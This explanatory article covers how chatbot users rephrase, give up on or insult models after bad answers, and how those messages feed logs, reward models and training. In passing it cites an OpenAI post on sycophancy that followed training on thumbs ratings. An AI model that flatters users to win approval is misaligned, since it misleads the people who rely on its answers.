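# How users change their prompts when AI models fail, and what that does to feedback data

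## What does it mean for a user to adapt, and how does a prompt become feedback data?

A prompt is the request a user types to a chatbot. If the answer is bad, many users write again, and the new message depends on what went wrong. Companies that run chatbots keep these messages and use some of them to judge their models and train new ones, so the way people cope with bad answers can affect the answers that later users get. Evidence comes from stored conversations, surveys in which people report what they do, and experiments in which researchers vary the wording of a prompt but keep the task the same.

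Suppose a tenant with a broken boiler asks a chatbot for a short email to the landlord. The model returns four paragraphs, two of them about housing law. The tenant then asks for an email in plain English of at most 80 words, and adds that the boiler has been off since Monday. The new answer is better but runs to 140 words. The tenant replies in capitals that the limit was 80 words and that the model is a useless idiot. The next email has 76 words. The tenant either writes "thanks" or copies the text and closes the window without replying.

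The request for 80 words is a *reformulation*, a new prompt that repeats an earlier request in different words after an unsatisfactory answer. The outburst in capitals asks for the same email but changes the prompt's *tone*, its social manner, which can range from flattering through neutral to insulting or threatening while the task stays the same. Both messages are examples of *adaptation*, a lasting or momentary change in how a user writes prompts in response to what a model did. The outburst also repeats the word limit, so nobody can tell from the transcript whether the insult, the reminder or chance produced the shorter email.

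The reformulation is a mixture too. The tenant had left out "since Monday", which a human secretary would also have needed. The tenant added "80 words at most" because this model writes at length; a person asked for a short email would probably have written one. In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) distinguished between these two kinds of change in prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. They sorted users' prompts into 107,051 threads, each holding one user's attempts at a single picture. In threads of ten or more prompts, the prompts grew longer, which suggests added detail. They also came to include more stock phrases such as "highly detailed" and "8K", which describe little of the scene but have a reputation among users for improving the picture. This preliminary evidence suggests that users were both supplying missing details and adapting to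 the model. A prompt worded to suit a model's known habits is an *adapted prompt*, as opposed to a *plain prompt* in the user's ordinary words.

### Repairs and habits

So far the tenant has only repaired one conversation. Suppose that a week later the tenant needs a note to an employer and opens a new chat with "80 words at most, plain English". The tenant now writes this out of habit, before any answer in the new chat has failed, and someone who reads only that chat can't tell that the wording began as a repair.

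In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied wording habits in about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. They analyzed only the first prompt of each session, separating the task from the phrases around it, so the study's design excludes repairs. Users settled on a small set of phrases within a few sessions and tended to reuse phrases from their earliest sessions. When they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording became more varied again.

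*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) also found that users' habits change little, based on six months of conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Individual users' messages became 6–10% more complex over time, measured by sentence length. The change across the whole user population was about three times as large, because newcomers wrote differently from people who had joined earlier. So a change in the average prompt in a company's records from one year to the next doesn't show that users have learned something, since different people may be writing.

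### What the company keeps

The tenant's messages go into a *deployment log*, the stored record of real conversations between users and a released model. Public logs give a fair idea of what these records contain. *WildChat* (2024) describes a log that researchers built by offering free access to ChatGPT models on a public website. They collected transcripts, IP addresses, and browser headers, which include the browser's version and preferred languages. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes a later release that also includes the model's name, the time, the number of turns, the detected language, the country and state, and automatic flags for toxic or redacted text. The boiler conversation would appear there as four user messages (three if the tenant left without sending a last message), the model's answers, and probably a toxicity flag.

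To see a habit in a log, a researcher has to link a user's conversations. The WildChat team replaced each IP address with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address, so conversations under one code may belong to one person. But some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation, and a whole office can share one address. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded 3,099 codes, covering 677,000 conversations, as likely shared networks. They also found that WildChat's users resemble the most active Copilot users far more than the casual ones. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public log, has no user identifiers, so researchers can use it to study repairs but not habits. To find related conversations in it, Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, had to group them by near-identical prompts.

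The boiler transcript so far contains no *explicit feedback*, which is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers. If the tenant presses the thumbs-down under the 140-word email, the click attaches one negative mark to that answer but does not by itself show the reason.

Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down can also change what happens to the rest of the conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stores the entire conversation for up to five years after a click, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. It may use the conversation to study user behaviour and to train models. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID and does not combine the feedback with the person's other conversations, so the data can show a user correcting a failed prompt but not whether that user does so habitually. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations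 unless the user opts out. Even then, clicking a thumb may release the whole conversation for training, including any insults the user typed, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

Meta's chatbot lets users put a heart on an answer, but only about 0.1% of the model's messages receive one, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. This scarcity is a reason to use *implicit feedback*, a judgement inferred from behaviour such as rephrasing a request, complaining or leaving. The tenant's reformulation and outburst both qualify. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) give a milder example in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, in which a user who asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot implies that the first plot fell short. They divide negative messages into four kinds, including rephrasing and requests for clarification.

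*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages sampled from WildChat. About 17% expressed dissatisfaction, 1% expressed approval, and the remaining 82% gave no clear verdict. Meta's 0.1% comes from a different product and counts something different, but the gap is wide enough to show why complaints are attractive as data.

Silence is harder to interpret. If the tenant closes the window, the email may have been perfect or useless. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) formalizes this problem, using copying an answer as the example. Let $Y^*$ be the user's true opinion of the answer (1 for good, 0 for bad), and let $T$ be 1 if the user reacts and 0 otherwise. The company sees only $Y$, which is 1 if the user copies the answer and 0 otherwise. Users copy an answer when they both like it and react to it.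 If they don't copy it, they may have disliked it, or they may have liked it and done nothing.

### From a choice to a score

Users judge one answer at a time when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or complain, but the most common way of training on human judgements requires comparisons. *Preference data* are records of which of two or more answers to a prompt someone preferred.

The boiler conversation seems to contain such a record, since the tenant rejected an email of 140 words and accepted one of 76. But the two emails answered different prompts, since the shorter one came after a reminder and an insult. For a clean pair, the company needs two answers to the same prompt, which it can pay people or ask users to compare. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers side by side and asked them to choose. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces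 one such screen, where the two answers are so close in content that the choice provides little information.

If the tenant had seen both emails in reply to the 80-word request and picked the short one, the record would hold the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. "Chosen" means only better than the alternative, and both answers may be poor. The prompt usually includes earlier turns as well as the latest message, so if the company had asked for the choice after the outburst, the outburst would be part of the record.

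A *reward model* is a model trained on preference data to score answers, whose scores then steer the training of another model. Engineers typically take a language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$:

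$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))}}$$

Training reduces the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs. Say the reward model gives the 76-word email a score of 1 and the 140-word email a score of 2. The gap is −1, so the predicted probability that the tenant prefers the short email is 27%, and the loss for this pair is 1.31. If training moves the scores to 3 and 1, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

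The comparison depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Likewise, a bad mood that lowers the tenant's opinion of both emails equally doesn't affect the result. But mood can affect a lone thumbs-down, since a furious user may mark down an answer that a calm one would have let pass.

Some reward models, however, are trained without pairs. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million single answers, each labelled by whether it had received a heart. Peng and colleagues rated follow-up messages on a scale from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction) and discarded unclear ones. On that scale, the tenant's outburst would give the 140-word email a 1 or a 2, and the "thanks" would give the 76-word email a 4. A silent exit would produce no label, because there is no follow-up message to classify.

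The scores then help train a later model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model in training writes responses to a prompt, reward signals from several sources rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Meta's variant sampled four answers to each prompt and updated the model on the selected one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. After training on many pairs like the tenant's, the later model should keep to an 80-word limit more often, but it might also write shorter emails for people who never asked for them.

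Users' wording enters training at two points. It is in the records used to train the reward model, and it can enter again when a later model is trained against that reward model, because companies can take the prompts for this stage from real traffic, as Meta did when it trained for hearts. The later model learns which answers score well when a prompt is worded that way. It does not learn to write such prompts, because engineers normally exclude the user's text from what the model has to predict, as Lambert explains.

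### Measuring a model and training one

A company can also use its log to measure a model without training it. Before a release, OpenAI runs small A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one, and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. In April 2025, it also added thumbs data to the reward signals used to train an update of GPT-4o. OpenAI lists both purposes for data that business customers agree to share from its programming interface. Meta used one reward model for both purposes. It used the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts to predict which candidate model would collect more hearts, and it used the same scores as a reward in training.

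The distinction between using feedback to measure models and using it to train them matters most when the feedback is misleading. Bad feedback used for measurement can lead a company to release the wrong version, but it doesn't change the versions themselves. Training on it builds the error into the model, which affects the answers that the next users adapt to. A company that uses the same signal for both has no independent check on that signal.

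The tenant's "80 words at most" is an input to the model and also a reaction to a model that wrote too much. A log full of such prompts is therefore not an independent sample of what people want, which is a problem for both measurement and training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warned that an image model trained on successful prompts could favour the wording users had picked up from the previous model even more strongly than that model did.

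## What do people do when the model gets it wrong?

Speech researchers studied how people correct computers long before chatbots. In *Modeling hyperarticulate speech during human-computer error resolution* (Oviatt, Levow and colleagues, 1996), people talked to a simulated system designed to make recognition errors. The study compared how each speaker said the same words just before and just after an error. The repeats took longer, with more and longer pauses and clearer sounds. A follow-up, *Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution* (Oviatt, Levow and colleagues, 1998), reports that in this early work, speech lasted 12% longer on average, with 92% more pauses, and the pauses were 75% longer. Speakers did not reliably get louder when they repeated a whole phrase, but when the system had got only part of a phrase wrong, they used pitch and loudness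 as well as length to make that part stand out.

Careful speech of this kind, or hyperarticulation, helps human listeners, but Levow (1998), in *Characterizing and Recognizing Spoken Corrections in Human-Computer Dialog*, found that users who tried to speak more clearly after an error lowered the system's accuracy. Oviatt and colleagues explain that engineers had trained the recognizers on ordinary speech from people who weren't correcting anything, so careful speech matched the stored patterns less well. An error could therefore lead users to speak in a way that caused another error.

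People still often have to repeat or rephrase what they say to voice assistants. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) followed older adults who used Amazon's Alexa at home for a month and counted 346 errors. Participants didn't retry after 108 of them. They retried after the other 238, and the first retry fixed 107. When it failed, they gave up in 43 cases and kept trying in 88. In the end they resolved 160 errors, a little under half. One participant complained that "you have to say the same thing in 50 million ways". Typing removes the problem of pronunciation, though a chatbot can still misunderstand a clearly typed request. In the survey *What should I say?* (2024), people reported changing their sentences less for chatbots than for voice assistants.

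### What ChatGPT users did after a bad answer

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of text repair in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*. They recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to look through their past 30 days of ChatGPT history and share conversations that contained bad answers. Participants marked each bad answer, chose one or more of seven types of complaint, which the researchers had drawn from a review of 59 papers, and rated their dissatisfaction from 1 to 10. If they had tried to fix the problem in a later prompt, they identified that prompt and rated how well it had worked.

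In all, 107 people submitted 511 bad answers from 307 conversations. The researchers removed unsuitable entries, such as those from conversations that participants barely remembered, had for fun or had with a model other than GPT-3.5. That left 377 answers from 94 people.

The transcripts show what people typed, but the ratings of severity and success depend on memory. The incidents can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT failed, because participants went looking for failures and earned an extra 75 pence for each additional one they reported in a conversation. The study can also include only failures that users noticed.

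The most common complaint was that the model had misunderstood what the user wanted, with 168 of the 522 complaints (32%). A single answer could receive several complaints. Users also complained about answers that were too general or unoriginal (107), poor format, length or attitude (106), and inaccuracy (83). Unexplained reasoning and refusals to answer drew 27 complaints each, and only four complaints concerned unethical or biased content.

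The order changes when failures are ranked by how dissatisfied they left users. Inaccurate answers averaged 6.5 out of 10 for dissatisfaction, refusals 6.4, misunderstandings 5.6 and shallow answers 5.1. Most of these gaps are small given how much the ratings varied, and the paper singles out only the difference between inaccurate and shallow answers as statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues sorted the users' next moves into four groups, plus doing nothing:

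| What the user did next | Times | Average rating of the result (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Spelled out the request, with more detail, context, or conditions on format or tone | 183 | 6.0 |
| Pointed out or corrected an error, or questioned the answer | 73 | 4.2 |
| Repeated the prompt, or asked for "more" or "another" | 45 | 4.0 |
| Switched to a different task or split the task up | 12 | 5.2 |
| Nothing | 164 | – |

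The tenant's "80 words at most" is a condition on format, which belongs in the first row. The 40 attempts with format conditions had an average rating of 6.5, slightly higher than the row as a whole. In two other attempts, users repeated the same prompt with emphasis, such as capitals or quotation marks. Both got a rating of 1, but two cases are too few to draw a conclusion from.

Spelling out the request resolved the complaint in 67% of cases. Each of the other approaches failed more often than it succeeded. Part of the advantage probably comes from information that only the user has. In *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models*, Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested automatic rewording, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo identified a prompt's purpose and a template reworded the prompt to suit it. Even when the model had identified the purpose correctly,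 users tended to prefer the answers to their original prompts. A template can make a request for an email more explicit, but it can't add facts the user left out, such as that the boiler has been off since Monday.

The paper's figures conflict on how many complaints users resolved overall. It reports that users tried to fix 66% of complaints and resolved 58% of those, which would mean they resolved about 38% of all complaints. But it gives the total as 28%, and its abstract describes the other 72% as unresolved "even when using tactics", which treats a share of all complaints as a share of attempts. By either total, most complaints went unresolved.

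The type of failure also affected what people did. After inaccurate answers, they mostly pointed out the error, and 57% of those complaints remained unresolved. After refusals, unexplained reasoning or unethical content, they often did nothing or ended the conversation. One participant left because "there was no common understanding" and further explanation seemed pointless.

### What users conclude from a failure

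Kim and colleagues also asked participants how well they understood the workings of language models, and compared those who rated themselves 1–3 out of 7 with those who chose 5–7. The low-knowledge group complained more about shallow answers and refusals, and the high-knowledge group more about accuracy and format. (The abstract says that low-knowledge users had more accuracy complaints, but the paper's own data show the reverse, at 12% of their complaints against 17%.)

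Both groups spelled out their requests about equally often, in roughly 40% of cases. The low-knowledge group repeated prompts more (15% against 6%) and corrected errors less (6% against 19%). They also more often did nothing (39% against 31%), but that difference disappears when each participant counts equally. The average low-knowledge user did nothing after 44% of failures, and the average high-knowledge user after 47%. A few people who submitted many incidents probably produced the gap, so I put little weight on the claim that novices give up more easily.

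High-knowledge users repeated prompts less often than low-knowledge users but found it more effective, giving it an average rating of 5.1 against 2.4. The researchers suggest that experienced users have a better sense of when to repeat a prompt. That seems plausible, since a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and then succeed. Repeating helps if the first answer was bad luck, but much less if the prompt left out necessary information.

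Telling those two situations apart is hard. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied how people without AI expertise go about it, using a prototype tool for designing a chatbot through written instructions. The tool supported systematic testing, but participants mostly tried things as they occurred to them. They expected instructions to work as they would with another person, and they drew general conclusions about what the model could do from a single failure or success.

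A single retry can mislead a user about whether a change to the prompt helped. Suppose a prompt produces a good answer 60% of the time. A user sees it fail, adds a sentence that makes no difference, and tries again. The second answer still has a 60% chance of being good, and if it is, the user may well credit the added sentence and keep it. If the second answer is bad, the user may instead decide that the model can't do the task at all. Both conclusions are wrong, and both can affect what the user types for months.

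### Newer models and longer records

GPT-3.5 is several generations behind the models people use in 2026, so the mix of complaints has probably changed. Kim and colleagues expected accuracy complaints to become rarer as models improved, but perhaps more severe as users' expectations rose. Their categories also fit single answers better than the work of a coding agent, which may edit many files before the user notices a mistake.

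Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) collected a much more recent record for *Bowling with ChatGPT*, although it measures other things. They asked 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their ChatGPT histories under EU data protection law and donate them. The resulting dataset, InVivoGPT, holds about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. Most of these people can't have been writing with researchers in mind, because they donated conversations they had already had, whereas WildChat's users knew from the start that their conversations would be shared.

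InVivoGPT does not label failures or repairs, so it can't show whether people still respond to bad answers as they did in 2023. But it does show that users began to take up the model's suggestions more often, such as an offer to continue or a request for more information. They did so in about 11% of conversations with more than one exchange before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and in almost 50% afterwards. A second message that adds detail used to be a fairly good sign that the first answer had fallen short, but now the user may just be answering a question from the model. GPT-4o labelled the conversations and agreed with human judges on this task only 75% of the time, so the percentages are rough, but the rise is large.

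How sociably people wrote to ChatGPT changed much less. Throughout the period, users addressed it somewhat like a person in 20–30% of their messages, for instance with "you", "please", slang or a greeting. The share of ChatGPT's own messages with human-like language, such as claims to be glad or sorry, roughly doubled over the same period, from about 30% to 60%.

Topics also shifted. The share of conversations about programming was 52% smaller with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and the share about health was 33% larger. This shift could reduce the number of corrections in a log even if the model made just as many mistakes, because a user can run broken code and see it fail, whereas a wrong answer about a medicine may look fine.

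InVivoGPT also suggests that public logs miss many of users' attempts to fix a failed response. Its conversations average 6.0 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for a sample of 300 WildChat users who met the same minimum level of activity. Shorter conversations leave less room for a second or third attempt.

Users' first messages also provide evidence of change over time. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), the team that found users reusing their early phrases, analyzed 211,414 opening requests that WildChat users wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. They used a language model to divide each message into the request itself, its context, any role the user assigned to the chatbot, and the remaining wording. If a user writes "Write an email to my landlord" and pastes in the landlord's last letter, the sentence is the request and the letter is context.

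The data on changes over time cover 2,092 people who had started at least ten conversations over more than two weeks. In their first conversations, these users mostly wrote one bare request or a simple combination of two. By the twentieth, bare requests were much less common, though still frequent, and more messages combined a request with context. Adding context was also the kind of repair that worked best in the ChatGPT study. Perhaps users learned from failures to supply context at the start, but they may also have brought harder tasks that needed more explanation. First messages alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

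The wording around the requests settled down too. Zhu and colleagues replaced the task-specific parts with placeholders, turned each remaining expression $U_i$ into a list of numbers, and measured how far it was from the most similar of the user's previous $k$ expressions:

$$d_i = \min_{1 \le j \le k} \left[1 - \mathrm{sim}(U_i, U_{i-j})\right]$$

A distance near zero means the user wrote almost the same request again. The average distance fell steadily as people gained experience. Favourite phrases alone could explain a low distance, so the researchers also shuffled each user's requests into random order 50 times. The real sequences showed more repetition than the shuffled ones, and the gap widened with experience. The gap was clearest when they compared each request with only the one before it, so users seem to repeat their recent habits more than their older ones. A phrase that someone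 adds after one unlucky failure could therefore persist, whether or not it ever helped.

### People who give up

Doing nothing was the second most common response in the ChatGPT study, at 34% of all responses. The share is higher when each participant counts equally, with the average person making no attempt to fix 47% of the bad answers they reported. Some stopped the conversation and others moved on to something else, so the log contains no complaint from them.

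Repeated trouble may also lead people to use a chatbot less. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates from December 2022 to January 2024. They labelled 10,536 messages and tested whether events in one week predicted how much a student used ChatGPT in the next. Each standard deviation of extra prompt revision predicted about 13 fewer interactions the following week. Expressions of frustration ("thats still wrong") predicted about 12 fewer.

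Apologies from ChatGPT predicted about 31 more. Ammari and colleagues take this to mean that an apology repairs the relationship, but I doubt the data can show that. ChatGPT typically apologizes after a user corrects it, so apologies and corrections tend to rise together. With dozens of predictors and so few students, the regression may have split one pattern into a large positive effect and several negative ones.

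A second analysis in the same paper, of how long students used ChatGPT before they stopped altogether, suggests the opposite. Students who got inconsistent answers had an estimated one hundredth of the risk of stopping (hazard ratio 0.01). One student kept going through 141 turns of errors. But the analysis fitted 23 predictors to 34 students and treated every student as having eventually stopped, so I wouldn't rely on its estimates. Heavy users also see more errors because they ask more questions. The safest reading is that trouble and reduced use go together from week to week in this small group, and that some motivated students persist anyway.

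Most public evidence comes from people who kept using the models. InVivoGPT required participants to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Karnam and colleagues found that only 837 of the 2.6 million users in a WildChat release met that standard, and that nearly 95% had a single conversation. Many of those single-conversation users may have got what they needed, or returned under a different IP address and been counted as new users. Others may have left after one bad answer. The long-term group in *Show or Tell?* made up only 11% of the users in that dataset but wrote 28% of the requests.

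When unhappy users leave, a model can look better than it is. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot and 20 of them regularly complain. If ten of the complainers give up and leave, and everyone else behaves as before, the share who complain falls from 20% to 11%. A company that tracked only complaints among current users would see an improvement, even though the model had not changed.

A user who switches to a rival chatbot may paste in an improved version of the request, which then looks like an ordinary first prompt. Neither company can tell from its own log that the user revised the prompt after a failure.

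## How often do people swear at, insult or threaten chatbots, and what sets them off?

Some users swear at the chatbot, as the tenant did, instead of giving up or calmly rephrasing. Estimates of how many people have done so range from 6% to more than half, largely because pollsters have asked different groups different questions. In the largest count of real messages, about a third of American chatbot users had done so, but the count comes from a marketing company, and it is unclear how the company got the messages.

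### What people tell pollsters

The lowest figure comes from Germany, where Bitkom, an IT industry association, surveyed 1,005 people, and 6% said they had insulted their AI bot, according to Heise's *Men insult AI bots*. By contrast, most people in a survey by Tidio, which sells customer-service chatbots, had sworn at a chatbot at least once, as Williams reports in *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*.

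Swearing and insulting are different acts. Someone who types "where is my damn parcel" has sworn, but may not remember it as an insult to the bot. The bots differ too. Many of Tidio's questions were about customer support, where people often arrive with a problem and are probably in a worse mood than someone who opens ChatGPT for a recipe. They also may not want a chatbot at all. About 30% of Tidio's respondents would rather wait for a human even when a chatbot is ready to answer.

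Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* covers how people usually talk to chatbots, voice assistants and automated services. Of 2,000 respondents, 48% described themselves as polite and 25% as functional, meaning that they ask for what they want without a "please" or "thanks". At most 27% gave any other answer, including rudeness. These figures are a poor measure of hostility, because someone who is polite on most days and swears once a month could truthfully choose "polite" here and still count among Tidio's swearers. A lack of courtesy doesn't imply hostility either. In YouGov research that KnowTechie reports, Americans with management responsibilities were the group most likely to use courteous words with AI, at 49%, but the other 51% may simply be brief.

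A question about whether someone has *ever* sworn also produces higher figures among people who use chatbots more. If a user has a probability $p$ of swearing in any one conversation, the probability of doing so at least once in $n$ conversations is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Swearing at chatbots can be fairly common among users even if it happens in only 1% of conversations. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations by 65,689 American adults over a year, or about 52 each. If everyone had 52 conversations and a 1% chance of swearing in each, 41% would swear at least once. The real share would be lower for the same number of outbursts, because some people swear far more than others.

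Survey results also depend on who is asked. About half of US adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 people. In a poll of all adults, people who have never used a chatbot will say they have never insulted one. If half of Bitkom's respondents were non-users, its 6% would amount to 12% of users.

Some people may also remember themselves as more polite than they were. In Talker Research's survey, 39% thought people's past behaviour towards AI would one day be taken into account, which gives them a reason to be polite, or at least to tell a pollster they are.

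### What Searchable counted

Analyses of stored messages don't rely on users to remember or admit what they wrote. In November 2026 the marketing company Searchable published an analysis of about 8 million messages that Americans had sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. According to the company's summary, quoted by the US radio station NEWStalk 870 in *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026), 33% of users had sworn at or insulted one of these chatbots in the past year. Of every 10,000 words that people typed or said to them, 19.1 were derogatory.

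If half of American adults use chatbots, 33% of users is about 17% of adults, which is still well above Bitkom's 6%. But the 33% counts someone who swore once in a year the same as someone who swears every day. By contrast, a few very abusive users can raise the word rate a lot, since one person who types 500 swear words adds as much to it as 50 people who type ten each.

Searchable also found that men used 33% more derogatory language than women. The gap was much wider in Bitkom's survey, where 9% of men and 3% of women said they had insulted a bot. Men may be more willing to admit it, but the comparison can't show this because Searchable measured words and Bitkom counted people, in different countries. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that users aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24, and that the rate in Nevada was twice that in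 New Jersey.

Searchable doesn't run any of the three chatbots, so it must have got the conversations from someone else. 葉 describes the messages as anonymous. A Ukrainian report, 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), says users "voluntarily" exchanged them with the chatbots, which may be a garbled way of saying that people volunteered to share them. Neither account gives the number of users or explains how Searchable recruited them or knew their age, sex and home state. The Rutgers team, by contrast, states that 73,852 people opted in to its panel and gives the months the data cover. Without such details from Searchable, it is hard to know whether the 33% applies to American users in general or only to the kind of people whose messages reached the company.

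It is also unclear how Searchable identified hostility. NEWStalk 870 describes the measure as the number of swear words or slurs per 10,000 words. A word list can produce that rate, but it can't show whom the words were aimed at. It could count the insult in "My boss called me a useless idiot, help me reply" and miss the hostility in "Brilliant, wrong for the fourth time", which contains no swear word. To conclude that a third of users had sworn *at* a chatbot, Searchable needed a way to judge whom each insult was meant for, and the news accounts don't describe one.

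According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, leaked source code showed that Anthropic's coding assistant checks prompts against fixed patterns for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". When it finds a match, it apparently logs that the user was negative. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analyzed the leak, said that a match doesn't change the model's answers. Kim thinks the purpose is to track whether frustration rises or falls between releases, and that pattern matching costs almost nothing, while having a language model read every prompt would be expensive.

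A crude list can work for that purpose as long as it misses roughly the same share of angry messages each time, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many people insult the model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology also warned that a signal collected for one purpose can end up being used for others. If a company trained a model on such flags, every misreading of "useless idiot" would mislabel an answer.

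### What provokes hostile messages

According to 葉, 52% of the hostile messages followed ignored instructions, wrong or invented answers, or misunderstood requests. Another 8% came after a chatbot refused a request on safety grounds or lectured the user. The remaining 40% could include messages from people who were angry about something other than the answer.

The tenant's outburst belongs in the first group, because the model had ignored the 80-word limit. Such failures also commonly cause ordinary complaints. In Kim and colleagues' study of ChatGPT users, misunderstandings and inaccuracies together made up 48% of complaints, while refusals made up only 5%.

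In Searchable's data, 8% of hostile messages followed refusals, but this share doesn't show how often a refusal provokes hostility, because refusals may be rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 2,000 contain an ordinary failure and 100 are refusals, and users send 100 hostile messages. If those messages divide as Searchable's did, 52 follow ordinary failures and eight follow refusals. Ordinary failures then provoke hostility 2.6% of the time and refusals 8% of the time, about three times as often. These counts are invented, and a real estimate would need the number of refusals in Searchable's data. Kim and colleagues' participants rated refusals among the most dissatisfying failures, so it wouldn't be surprising if refusals provoked more than their share of hostility.

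Most dissatisfaction probably involves no abuse. Peng and colleagues found some form of dissatisfaction in about 17% of follow-up messages in WildChat. That figure includes polite corrections, so hostile complaints must make up a smaller share.

### Why insults and unsolved problems go together

Searchable also compared what happened after complaints with swearing and after calm corrections. 24 Канал gives these figures, which it attributes to Searchable's heads of content and digital PR:

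| By the end of the conversation | Complaints with swearing | Calm corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 31% | 41% |
| Not fixed | 35% | 24% |
| Neither (by subtraction) | 34% | 35% |

葉 instead reports that 24% of problems were resolved when users insulted the chatbot and 35% when they didn't. The Ukrainian account gives these numbers as the shares left unresolved, with 35% when users insulted the chatbot and 24% when they didn't. The Ukrainian version is probably right, because its figures for resolved and unresolved problems are consistent with each other, and a reporter could easily have mistaken the unresolved shares for the resolved ones. In both versions, problems were less likely to be resolved when the user insulted the chatbot.

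Some journalists took this to mean that swearing makes chatbots perform worse. The full headline of Caddy's *Stop swearing at ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that rudeness "could be making its answers worse", and NEWStalk 870 says that chatbots have feelings and that abuse degrades their performance. A Russian report, CNews' *Каждый третй пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026), concludes that rude users are hurting themselves. But users are likely to swear when several attempts to fix a problem have already failed, and such problems are harder to fix whatever the user types next.

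This alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose there are two kinds of problem. Easy ones get fixed after 50% of complaints and stubborn ones after 20%, and tone makes no difference to either. People complain calmly about most easy problems and tend to swear at stubborn ones:

- Of 1,000 calm complaints, 700 concern easy problems and 300 stubborn ones. The model fixes 350 and 60, or 41% of the total.
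- Of 1,000 complaints with swearing, 370 concern easy problems and 630 stubborn ones. The model fixes 185 and 126, or 31% of the total.

The example produces the same two figures as Searchable, even though swearing has no effect in it. The comparison therefore can't tell whether the cause is the insult or a hard problem, though the example doesn't prove that swearing is harmless.

The information in the messages may matter too, since 24 Канал describes the comparison group as calm *and clear* corrections. A user who writes "the limit was 80 words and this has 140" tells the model what to fix, unlike one who writes only "you useless idiot". If the second user gets a worse answer, the cause may be the missing information rather than the insult.

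A transcript may not show whether a problem was fixed. If Searchable relied on what users wrote next, it may have counted a "thanks" as success and missed fixes that users never acknowledged. Angry users probably thank chatbots less often, so more of their solved problems could have been counted as unsolved. They may also give up sooner, before the attempt that would have worked.

It would be better to match conversations by task and number of failed attempts, then compare what happened after calm and hostile messages. This still wouldn't account for differences in mood and patience between users. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher assigns the tone. In one experiment, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, GPT-4o answered 50 multiple-choice questions more accurately as the prompts grew ruder.

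NEWStalk 870 passes on practical advice that applies whether or not insults do harm: users should start a new chat when the old one stops making progress, leave out polite or rude preambles, and explain exactly what went wrong. Explaining what went wrong is sensible but may not be enough, since Kim and colleagues' participants had more success when they also spelled out what they wanted.

### Capitals and threats

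A count of swear words misses other forms of anger, such as shouting in capitals ("THE LIMIT WAS 80 WORDS") and threats ("get this right or I'm cancelling my subscription"). Neither message would add to Searchable's rate of 19.1, so that figure doesn't measure how often people shout at chatbots or threaten them.

Counting capitals is an unreliable way to measure anger, because users also paste in headings, legal notices and computer code, and some people type everything in capitals. A researcher would do better to remove pasted text and compare each message with the same user's earlier ones. If the tenant had written in ordinary letters until the second failure, the switch to capitals would suggest anger.

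Threats are harder to identify from the words alone. "I'll lose my job if this is wrong" may be an attempt to pressure the model or simply true. A tenant who asks for a letter threatening to take the landlord to court is threatening the landlord, not the model. A person or another language model has to read the conversation and decide who is threatening whom.

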